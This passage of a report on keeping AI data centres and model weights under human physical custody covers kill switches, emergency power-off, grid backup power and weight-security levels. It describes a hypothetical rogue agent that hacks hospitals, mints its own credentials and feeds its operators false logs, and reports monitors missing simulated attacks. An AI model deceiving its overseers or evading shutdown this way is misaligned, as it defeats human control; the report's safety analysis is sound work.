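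CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but a machine that could not finish starting usually could not download a correction. GeekWire reported that the remedy was to start each computer in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, the person at the keyboard might first have to type in a 48-digit recovery key. Tom's Hardware noted in *Microsoft releases CrowdStrike Recovery Tool* that manual repair could take a long time where only a few people knew how to do it or had permission, and that some organisations had hundreds or thousands of machines to repair.

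At ten minutes per repair, fixing 8.5 million machines by hand would have taken about 1.4 million hours. This is an upper estimate for that pace, since some computers recovered after repeated restarts and Microsoft soon supplied a tool that automated part of the job. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help its customers, but 500 engineers without other help would have needed about 2,800 hours each, well over a year of full-time work. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were back online within a week. That was possible because thousands of organisations had their own staff near the machines, all working at the same time.

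In a data centre, ten technicians who spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 servers would need about 167 hours, or nearly a week of working around the clock. Custodians can't count on checking or cleaning machines individually during an emergency, so they need controls that act on many machines at once.

### Two years under the sea

While Facebook and the customers of CrowdStrike depended on people who could reach the equipment, Microsoft tested a data centre that nobody could enter. In spring 2018 its Project Natick team lowered a sealed steel cylinder full of servers 117 feet to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, and monitored it remotely until July 2020. Six of the 855 servers failed in a little over 25 months, according to the trade publication DCD. Eight of the 135 servers that Microsoft kept in an ordinary data centre for comparison failed.

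| | Servers | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the sea | 855 | 6 | 0.7% |
| On land | 135 | 8 | 5.9% |

These figures match Microsoft's report that the servers under water failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land. A separate Microsoft article gives 864 servers in the cylinder, which barely changes the rate. The eightfold difference is only a rough estimate because so few servers failed. A standard 95% confidence interval puts the failure rate on land at about 3 to 24 times the rate under water, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

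Project Natick cannot show how much of the improvement came from keeping people out. The team had filled the cylinder with dry nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and the sea kept the temperature steady. Microsoft thought the nitrogen and the absence of people to bump components were the main reasons, but presented this as a hypothesis for its engineers to check. To isolate the effect of people, Microsoft would have needed another group of servers in the same nitrogen and at the same temperature, with technicians working on them.

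Even if people caused most of the extra failures on land, they did so by handling the machines. A custodian can sit in the next room and leave the machines alone until an emergency. Natick is therefore a better argument for limiting routine work inside a server hall than for leaving the building empty.

Natick's team also made no repairs. When a server failed, they took it offline and left it in place, and the plan for later versions was to replace everything about every five years. AI companies may find that harder to accept because their servers cost far more and a single training run depends on thousands of chips working together. All About Industries, a trade publication, argues that AI hardware needs continuous work on the racks, which is impractical under water.

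Meta's experience suggests that less of this work is urgent than one might expect. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the company recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of these, but automated systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Someone still has to replace the broken parts, but this can usually wait.

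Raising the cylinder took a full day and unusually calm seas, so nobody could have inspected a server quickly. Stopping the servers would have been easier, because their electricity came through a cable from the Orkney grid and a person on shore could have cut the supply. A custodian therefore does not always have to be near the computer, as long as they can physically reach something it needs to run.

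Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's data centres, told DCD that the project had worked but that the company was not building undersea data centres anywhere.

### How often people cause outages

Surveys of data-centre operators support the idea that people cause trouble. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that 92% of 220 respondents to an Uptime Institute survey thought human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages of the past three years. About three in ten called it a major contributor. When asked what form the errors took, 59% of 199 respondents chose staff failing to follow procedures, and 36% chose procedures that were themselves wrong.

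Some of the worst recent cases involved people working on the equipment. In late 2025, a mistake during cooling-system maintenance at a CyrusOne data centre stopped trading on CME Group's exchanges for 11 hours. Earlier that year, a battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a South Korean government data centre. The fire disrupted hundreds of public systems and destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data.

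The survey does not show that an empty building would avoid 92% of outages, because it counts mistakes by anyone, including an engineer who sends a bad command from another country, as happened at Facebook. "Contributed" is also a broad term, since almost any failure involves a part that somebody might have tested better. Respondents did not estimate how many outages their staff had prevented or shortened. Nearly a quarter of those who described the errors named too few staff as one of the causes.

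Automation removes some mistakes, but Uptime Institute (2026) warned that more of it can cause different kinds of problems. Facebook had automated the check on dangerous commands, and the check failed. In the same survey, firmware and software faults were the most common cause of major outages in computer systems, just ahead of configuration errors. The institute has not yet analysed the newest AI data centres in detail, so nobody knows whether people cause a larger or smaller share of outages there.

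For a custody programme, the finding about procedures is the most worrying. Custodians would spend nearly all their time waiting for an event that may never happen, like the crews at Minot, who let their checks lapse over the years. Maintenance work would keep them alert and familiar with the equipment, but it would also mean people were handling the hardware inside the racks again.

### What custodians would cost

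Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. An employee who has a 40-hour week and is away for six weeks a year, on holiday, on training courses or ill, averages about 35.4 hours. The post therefore needs 168 ÷ 35.4, or about 4.7 people, which in practice means five. A post that always needs two people takes about ten.

Assuming each custodian costs the company $150,000 a year, including benefits and training, a two-person post costs about $1.5 million a year. A site that wanted highly skilled engineers would pay more. A very large site might need several posts because one pair could not cover all its buildings. Five posts would take 50 people and cost $7.5 million a year.

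The computers cost far more than the custodians would. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that an AI data centre using a gigawatt of power would cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including the chips. Spreading the lower figure evenly over five years gives $10 billion a year, before electricity. Fifty custodians would add less than 0.1% to that, and 500 would add 0.75%.

At that rate, an hour of the site's time is worth about $1.1 million. One unnecessary seven-hour shutdown of the whole site would cost more than a year's wages for the 50 custodians. A company deciding whether to employ them should worry more about how often they might stop the machines by mistake than about their pay.

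Custodians' wages are a larger share of the cost at small sites. At the same price per megawatt, a five-megawatt hall would cost about $250 million, or $50 million a year. Staffing a single two-person post would add 3%. For a few racks in a rented building, the custodians could cost more than the computers. A company that wants physical custody therefore has a financial reason to keep its most dangerous models at a few large sites.

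Large AI data centres already employ enough people to fill such posts, judging by the permanent jobs their owners have promised.

| Site | Investment first announced | Permanent jobs promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | $3.3 billion | About 500 |
| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana | $10 billion | 500 or more |
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | $1.5 billion | About 100 |

Companies make these promises while seeking local support, so the true numbers may be lower. The numbers also cover many kinds of work, not all of it near the servers. If all 100 people at El Paso worked in rotating shifts, about 21 would be there at any moment, but most will probably work during the day. Custody depends on how many authorised people are within reach of the controls at three in the morning, and companies do not usually announce that number.

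### Robots that can reach the racks

AI servers are also becoming too heavy for people to move easily. Walsh told DCD that Microsoft was looking at robots mainly for this reason, but that the company still needed people. Novva, a Utah company, has used four-legged robots from Boston Dynamics to patrol its halls and check temperatures. Microsoft researchers have also worked on robots that can unplug, clean and reconnect the optical parts that link servers. These robots do specific jobs and are far from replacing a whole maintenance crew.

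Maintenance robots could weaken one of the main advantages of physical custody, because an intruder who has taken one over might be able to plug a cable back in after a custodian has pulled it out, close a manual breaker or move a drive. A site that uses such robots would need to keep them away from its emergency controls, with a locked door or a barrier they cannot open, and give custodians a way to stop the robots first.

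### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI computers where no custodian could reach them. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites under the name Starmind. They would orbit at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres. A week later Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). According to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026), this hardware will go into the Starmind satellites.

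Others have started smaller. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and used it to run and train small language models. The same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to link satellites carrying its own AI chips, and said it would launch two prototypes by early 2027.

A million satellites may never be launched, and Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year would need thousands of launches annually, but regulators have approved or cleared only about 145 a year for its Starship rocket. Four independent cost models estimate that computing in orbit would cost roughly one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. The licence requires only one satellite by November 2033. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company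 that opposed SpaceX's application, but even considerable bias would not account for the gap between the launches needed and those approved or cleared.

Even a pilot fleet of satellites would raise the problem of custody. An operator can stop a satellite only over a radio or laser link, and an intruder would use the same kind of link to take it over. Solar panels power the satellite, so unlike Natick it has no cable that someone on the ground could disconnect. Custodians could shut down the ground stations, which would cut the satellite's contact with Earth if nobody else had a compatible station. But its computers would keep running, and satellites with links to one another might still exchange data. Waiting for the satellite to fall would also be impractical, because that takes years from an altitude of 500 kilometres and can take centuries from 1,000.

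Orbit does protect against some of the dangers that custodians bring. A satellite has no technicians on site who could be bribed to steal a drive, or who could accidentally knock a cable loose while changing a part. Anyone who wants to tamper with the hardware by hand has to do it before launch, so the builders could concentrate their inspections on that stage.

They could also install a hardwired timer that cuts power to the AI chips unless the satellite regularly receives a fresh code from the ground. People in a guarded room would hold the codes and could shut the chips down by withholding them, much as a coded lock keeps a nuclear weapon unusable by default. The timer would have to be separate from the computers it controls, or an intruder could reset it. An attacker could also shut the chips down by jamming the signal, and a timer that failed in the off position would leave an expensive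 satellite useless because nobody could go up to restart it by hand.

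## Switching off an AI data centre from the inside

A custodian can reach the cables in a data centre on the ground, unlike those in one in orbit. Pulling the right cables stops a machine whatever software it is running. But a large site has thousands of cables and several power sources, and often more than one company has a say in whether anyone may touch them.

### What to cut, and in what order

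A custodian can cut the fibre that carries data in and out of the building, the power to a rack or a whole room, or the cooling.

| Cut | What stops | What continues | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network fibre | Traffic to and from other sites | The AI system, and its control of equipment inside the building | Plug the fibre back in |
| Rack power | The servers in that rack | Every other rack | Restart the servers |
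| Room power | Everything in the room | Other rooms | Restart the room in stages, perhaps over hours |
| Cooling | Nothing at first | The servers, until they overheat | Replace any parts the heat has damaged |

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts shutdown mechanisms into "intervention levels" that run from hardware and buildings to software and networks. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch but may not own the AI system. An action at any level can be narrow or broad, so the owner of a data centre could disconnect one chip or the entire site. The guide advises anyone considering a shutdown to ask first which action would halt the incident with the least disruption.

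A custodian should usually cut the network fibre first. This keeps a model from copying itself to another site and an outside attacker from sending commands, and it preserves the contents of the servers' memory for investigators. The model keeps running, though, and may still control doors or cooling through the building's internal network. The custodian should therefore cut power next, starting with the racks under suspicion. If nobody knows which racks those are, cutting power to the whole room is safer.

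Cutting the fibre isolates a data centre only if the custodian also finds and cuts every other connection. The attackers who stopped a Polish heat plant in 2025 came in over a private mobile-phone network, which a search of the plant's internet cables would have missed. A data centre may likewise have a spare radio link or a separate line for out-of-band management. The custodian needs a current list of these links, preferably on paper.

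Custodians at the rack should pull the plugs or open a breaker by hand, because an intruder could turn the outlets of a networked power strip back on. Electricians routinely padlock an open breaker so that a colleague does not close it by mistake, and custodians could do the same.

Cutting the cooling is the last resort and makes sense only if the custodian cannot reach the power supply. The model keeps running while the room heats up, and the heat may ruin equipment that a power cut would have left intact.

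### The emergency power-off button

Many server rooms have a button that cuts all their power at once. According to TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code*, it is often a big red push-button near the exit, designed to let firefighters shut off the electricity quickly. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a server room at the university with a button at each exit door, any of which cuts power to every machine and circuit in the room.

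The American rules date back to a 1959 fire in a Pentagon data centre. It started when someone stored magnetic tape too close to a lamp, according to IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of Failure* (2017). The National Fire Protection Association responded with a standard for protecting computer rooms. The association also publishes the National Electrical Code, whose Article 645 covers the wiring of these rooms. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You*, Article 645 requires "a means" to disconnect all electronic equipment in the room, with controls within easy reach at the main exits. A similar control must shut off the room's dedicated cooling and close its fire dampers.

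Firefighters need a special control because shutting off a building's main supply may not cut power to its computer room. The computers have a battery system and perhaps a generator, as Lamendola explains in *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips*.

The code requires a button only if the designer chooses to follow Article 645 instead of the code's ordinary chapters. Article 645 allows more relaxed wiring in exchange for meeting six conditions, which Electrical Contractor's *Applying Article 645* lists. One is a means of disconnection, and another is that only people who operate or maintain the equipment may occupy the room. State rules may be stricter, and the California Code of Regulations' *Disconnecting Means* has its own requirement for cutting a computer room's power and cooling.

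Operators dislike the emergency power off button because one push can stop everything. People have pressed it by accident and as sabotage. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* describes accidental presses as historically a major cause of data-centre outages, usually because somebody mistook the button for a door release. Restoring power may not end the outage, since the computers had no chance to shut down properly. UC San Diego fits protective covers and tells people to contact staff first if there is a danger in the room, and to press the button themselves only if no staff are available.

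The association relaxed the code in 2011 after years of industry lobbying. A site can now put a single switch in a nearby room, with the inspector's approval. Moving the switch reduces accidents, but a custodian in the server hall has to know where it is and be able to get into that room during an emergency.

Sites that must run continuously for public safety, national security or business continuity can remove the buttons. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* gives the main conditions: an approved plan for disconnecting the power, qualified staff on site at all hours, and adequate fire protection. This exception comes close to a legal requirement for physical custody, because it lets sites use trained people in place of the button. But the code's drafters had fire in mind, and a plan that relies on building-management software to open the breakers could fail in a takeover.

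Custodians want the emergency shutoff button because it works quickly, needs no password and does not depend on anyone knowing which server is at fault. Operators dislike it for much the same reasons. The US government's catalogue of security controls specifies a shutoff that people can use without approaching the endangered equipment. An older version, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff*, adds protection against accidental or unauthorised use at high-risk sites. A cover and an alarm would provide some of that protection without delaying a custodian much, whereas a lock whose key is in a manager's office would delay them far more.

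### Why cutting the grid supply fails

If an official outside the building has the electricity company disconnect the site to stop the machines, the backup power is designed to keep them running.

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the usual backup sequence in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. When the grid voltage falters, batteries instantly take over and can power the servers briefly, but long enough for a generator to start. Some sites use a few large battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts, while others put a small unit of 3 or 4 kilowatts in each rack. A third design uses a heavy spinning flywheel to supply power until a diesel engine starts.

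Custodians have to know whether the batteries are in a separate room or in the racks. If they are in a separate room, opening the breakers between them and the servers stops the servers immediately. If they are in the racks, the servers will keep running for a short time after the room loses power. A ten-megawatt hall with four-kilowatt units would have 2,500 of them, so it would be quicker to stop the generators, open the room's breakers and let the batteries run down than to unplug each unit.

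Data centres in and around northern Virginia, one of the world's densest clusters, have unexpectedly switched to backup power several times. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many of the data centres had equipment that counts such dips and typically moves the site to backup power after three in a minute. About 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid, and most of it stayed off for hours because someone has to reconnect these systems manually.

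A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, a line failed at 7:56 a.m. and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the voltage on the grid, which caused a second group to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of demand on its system. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes a preliminary finding that the customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

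Backup power can keep a data centre running for days. After a fire at a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, nearby data centres ran on it for "several days", according to state officials cited by The BayNet. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that households could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

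A custodian who shut down a very large site would also disturb the grid, though probably not dangerously. A one-gigawatt site would remove only about a quarter of the demand lost in the July 2026 event, when PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. Shutting down many such sites at once would be riskier, and NERC warns that reconnecting large loads in an uncontrolled way could also cause trouble.

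### A ladder of responses

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (October 2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues at Brown University and elsewhere examine what American authorities could do if an AI system escaped its operators' control. They list the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting off the grid supply last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who carries it out | Why it might fail |
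|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
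| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre landlords | Someone misses a connection, or the legal powers do not fit |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system has computers abroad |

Neither federal nor state officials could lawfully carry out the sixth response quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for disconnecting an industrial site in such an emergency, or account for the possibility that autonomous activity inside a computing site could endanger people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues see a court order as the realistic route. Obtaining one might take long enough for the system to copy itself elsewhere.

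One paper lists five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including trouble finding the hardware and uncertainty about who has legal authority. Another is backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection.

The analysis concerns a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, because in a threat to civilisation officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation data centre, a building where companies rent space for their computers. Over several weeks the AI agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials for itself and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring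 shows nothing wrong. The developer has no control over the agent or the machines.

The early responses could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, has had its own systems turned against it, or cannot get people to agree in time that control has been lost. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system could cause all these failures at once by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge.

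### Custody at the fourth rung

On-site custody belongs to the data-centre operator, on the fourth rung. It helps most when the operator is unreachable, because a custodian who already has permission to act can still shut off the machines if headquarters has lost its network or nobody answers the phone.

Custody also helps when an attacker has compromised the operator's computers, provided the breakers are hardwired and the custodian does not rely on those computers for instructions. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against a mandatory kill switch, opens with a scenario it treats as science fiction, in which an AI system changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out its controllers. A person at a manual breaker could still cut the power despite the new passwords.

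An operator that doesn't want to shut down its data centre is harder to deal with, because the custodian usually works for it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, who thinks companies have little incentive to use a kill switch even when building one is trivial. Shutting down a system costs them money and may help their competitors.

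The incentives get worse when other people would suffer the harm. Suppose a shutdown costs an operator $8 million, roughly the value of seven hours' computing at a one-gigawatt site, and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the alarm is genuine. For society, the shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of a genuine alarm is above 0.8% (8 ÷ 1,000). If the operator would have to pay for only $50 million of the damage, shutting down saves it money only if that chance is above 16% (8 ÷ 50). A custodian who follows company policy would leave the machines on in many cases where a shutdown would be better for society. A legal duty to act, or protection from lawsuits over false alarms, could reduce the gap.

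Brown's leased data centre is a hard case for a custodian. Technicians could reach the racks and could probably open a breaker. But they would probably not notice anything wrong, because the racks would look normal and the firm's logs would be false. They would also hesitate to cut off a paying customer without clear authority. The agent would have been active for weeks before anyone knew, and there might be little time left to act once it was discovered. Colgan and colleagues simply assume that the threat is confined to the site.

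Two of these weaknesses have fairly cheap remedies. The landlord could give victims and investigators a telephone line to the people on site, and the lease could state what evidence lets them disconnect a tenant. A custodian could then also carry out part of the fifth rung. Officials outside would have to contact many private carriers to block every network path, whereas a person inside can unplug the fibres where they enter the building or the tenant's racks.

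Custodians will often have to rely on software to raise the alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Under the company's new procedure, staff who receive such an alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Detection is still unreliable. When Anthropic ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its monitors ten times, the monitors missed half of the attacks in every run and caught only eight in all ten.

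OpenAI's rule would also suit custodians, because under it hesitation leads to a shutdown. A custodian could disconnect the racks half an hour after an alarm unless an authorised person had ruled the alarm false. An attacker would then try to impersonate that person, so the custodian would need a way to check the identity of anyone calling off the shutdown without relying on the suspect network.

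Switching off a data centre does not help if the AI system has already moved elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and note that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can do so before people detect it and order a shutdown, the shutdown is unlikely to work. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could train the model. Custodians at the largest data centres would leave many of these sites uncovered. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes faster shutdown of servers and data centres as perhaps "a minor palliative" for rapid gains in AI power.

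### Switches that work from a distance

Vermeer thinks a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial", since "you literally unplug a cable", but considers a global one almost impossible. He believes local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far. For a system that has spread around the world, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considered drastic options: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system.

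Some researchers would build the off switch into the chips. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that each data-centre chip should run only while it receives a regular message from the authorities, perhaps every minute. Axios describes a similar 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think-tank, for chips that need a valid "operating license". The main advantage of this approach is that it could stop a copy of an AI even if nobody knows where it is. But countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every advanced AI chip, and existing versions of the mechanism would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

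Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected built-in kill switches in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that kill switches and secret access points would help hackers and hostile states, because anyone who learned to use them could disable the equipment. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since Chinese regulators had questioned it days earlier about possible security risks in chips it sold in China. Reber's technical point is still a good one, because a remote switch that can stop every chip is an attractive target.

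| | Hardwired switch on site | Remote switch in the chips |
|---|---|---|
| To cause a false shutdown, an attacker must | Enter the site, or bribe or deceive a custodian | Steal the signing key, or block the signal |
| To prevent a real shutdown, an attacker must | Delay or win over the custodian | Forge the signal, or disable the check on the chip |
| One successful attack affects | One room or site | Possibly every chip that relies on the same key |
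| Copies at unknown sites | Continue | Stop, if their chips have the switch |

Suppose a company has ten sites, all controlled by one remote switch that an attacker has a 1% chance of hijacking each year. Every false shutdown would stop all ten sites, so the company would lose one-tenth of a site a year on average. Ten separate local switches, each with the same 1% risk, would give the same average loss. At least one false shutdown would then occur in about 9.6% of years (1 − 0.99^10), but all ten sites would almost never go down together unless someone coordinated the attacks.

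A signal that chips must receive continuously can also fail by accident. One message a minute is 525,600 a year. If one in a million failed to arrive, and a single miss stopped the chips, the chance of at least one accidental stop each year would be about 41%. Chips that tolerated several missed messages would avoid most of these stops, but a hijacked system could then run for a few more minutes.

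Software kill switches are easier to install than physical ones, and a company could use both. Salesforce's MuleSoft, for example, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs. It can halt a single request or a whole company account, so it is far more selective than a breaker. But it works only while its owner controls it, and a custodian with a breaker is useful mainly when the owner has lost that control.

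Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of a set of actions that stop, isolate or safely reduce a system, rather than a switch. He thinks these actions will fail unless companies decide in advance how to respond. The same applies to a person beside a breaker, who should not have to work out the policy during the emergency.

### What lawmakers have proposed

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in summer 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Hall reported in September that it was still in committee. According to the German broadcaster DW, the bill is meant to have companies disable technical processes rather than use a physical switch. The duty would fall on developers, but in Brown's leased data centre the developers had no control over the agent or the hardware.

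California has gone further on who could order a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that asked for an assessment of a mandatory kill switch, with an independent organisation continuing to verify that it works (Pearl, 2026, *Newsom Executive Order Contains Eyebrow-Raising AI Kill Switch Proposal*). In November a panel of experts recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. The recommendations listed in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) include no requirement for people at the data centre.

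*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a proposal under consideration to embed independent third parties in AI companies, where they would check safety frameworks and evaluations. They are California's closest equivalent to custodians. They might notice a problem early, but the proposal did not give them access to a breaker. A mandatory shutdown demonstration could do more for custody if regulators asked companies to perform it with their remote controls switched off.

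Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. A state official with the power to order a shutdown still needs somebody to carry it out, and if the developer cannot, it will probably have to be someone inside the data centre.

In September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). *Лондон против экстренного рубильника для ИИ* (hronika.info, 2026), a Russian-language news report, says that one of them, Lord Clement-Jones, said regulators lacked flexible means of disconnecting systems physically or digitally. The British government refused to create such powers, and the Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call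 for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*).

The government rejected a "kill switch" because blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a strong objection to blocking access to a foreign model, but a weaker one to disconnecting a hijacked system running in a British data centre. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government proposed broad powers in October to inspect AI companies and test their systems. Inspectors with such powers could at least check whether a data centre has a working manual shutoff and someone on duty who is authorised to use it.

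## Keeping model weights in guarded rooms

A manual shutoff stops the machines in one building, but it has no effect on a copy of the model that has already left. Custodians therefore have to guard the weights as well as the hardware, and the weights are harder to guard. A count will reveal that a warhead or a disk drive has been stolen, but copying a file leaves the original in place and working, so custodians could check every rack and not know that someone had taken a copy of the model.

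Nobody can reliably undo a leak of model weights. RAND (2024) cited one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked for good. Anyone who has the weights can also skip training, the most expensive part of building a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a trained model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand word fragments. A thief would still need suitable chips and the model's architecture, but might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

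### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the kind of attacker each should stop. The table gives some of the physical measures RAND assigns to the first four levels. The entry for SL5 comes from a later draft standard.

| Level | Should stop | Physical protection |
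|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Whatever the cloud provider's data centre offers |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Guards, and a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, and searches for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | More guards, a log of all access, and no personal devices near the weights |
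| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Shielded rooms where nobody works alone |

Seven of the 38 methods depend on physical access, ranging from planting a small device to a military takeover of the site. Custodians are most useful against these. Five more work through people, for example by bribing an employee or getting a spy hired, and every custodian is another possible target. Most of the rest go through software, suppliers or the network, where custodians make little difference. The methods are not equally likely, so these counts don't measure risk, but they support RAND's warning that strong security against one kind of attack leaves an organisation open to the others.

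### The draft standard for Level 5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and government specialists, published a first draft of what Level 5 would require. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. They are mainly concerned with AI companies that are close to automating their own research, and want those companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specially designed chips.

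The draft places all the protected computers in "Red Zones", rooms built to the US government's rules for secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier. Computers give off faint signals that an eavesdropper can decode, so the rooms have shielding to block radio signals and equipment to smooth the power supply. The network inside has no outside connection, although it can link several of the company's own sites through encrypted lines.

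Within this network, "Weight Enclaves" hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Their servers are in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Only code that the company has tested and digitally signed may run there, and nobody may write and run programs on the spot.

The access rules resemble those for nuclear weapons. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors' technicians and employees with the second-highest clearance, needs a continuous escort with the highest clearance. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, with sensors to stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. They may not bring in wireless devices, and the rooms may not contain cameras, microphones or video-conferencing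 equipment.

Sensitive commands require dual authorisation, meaning approval by two people. For operations on the weights, at least one of them must hold the top clearance. The draft suggests enforcing dual authorisation with cryptography by giving each person only part of a secret, much as the early locks on nuclear weapons split a code between two people.

Each enclave must fit inside one building. A company may have several, but it may not connect them directly by network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted storage media. These rules could seriously burden a company that trains one model across distant sites, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work if couriers carried the updates once a day, but they call the idea speculative and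 admit it may prove infeasible.

One weakness of the draft that a custody programme would inherit is that the company largely checks itself. Its own security chief or site manager certifies the rooms, and its own staff vet the custodians and recheck them every 13 months. The American military was in a similar position once its officers became the custodians of its own bombs. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance, and whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

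The other weakness is that outside data still has to come in, because models need new training material. The draft has the company hold this data in a separate area, screen it automatically and have people review whatever the software flags, but no known screening method works reliably against a skilled attacker. The malicious software at Natanz also came in with things the plant had allowed inside.

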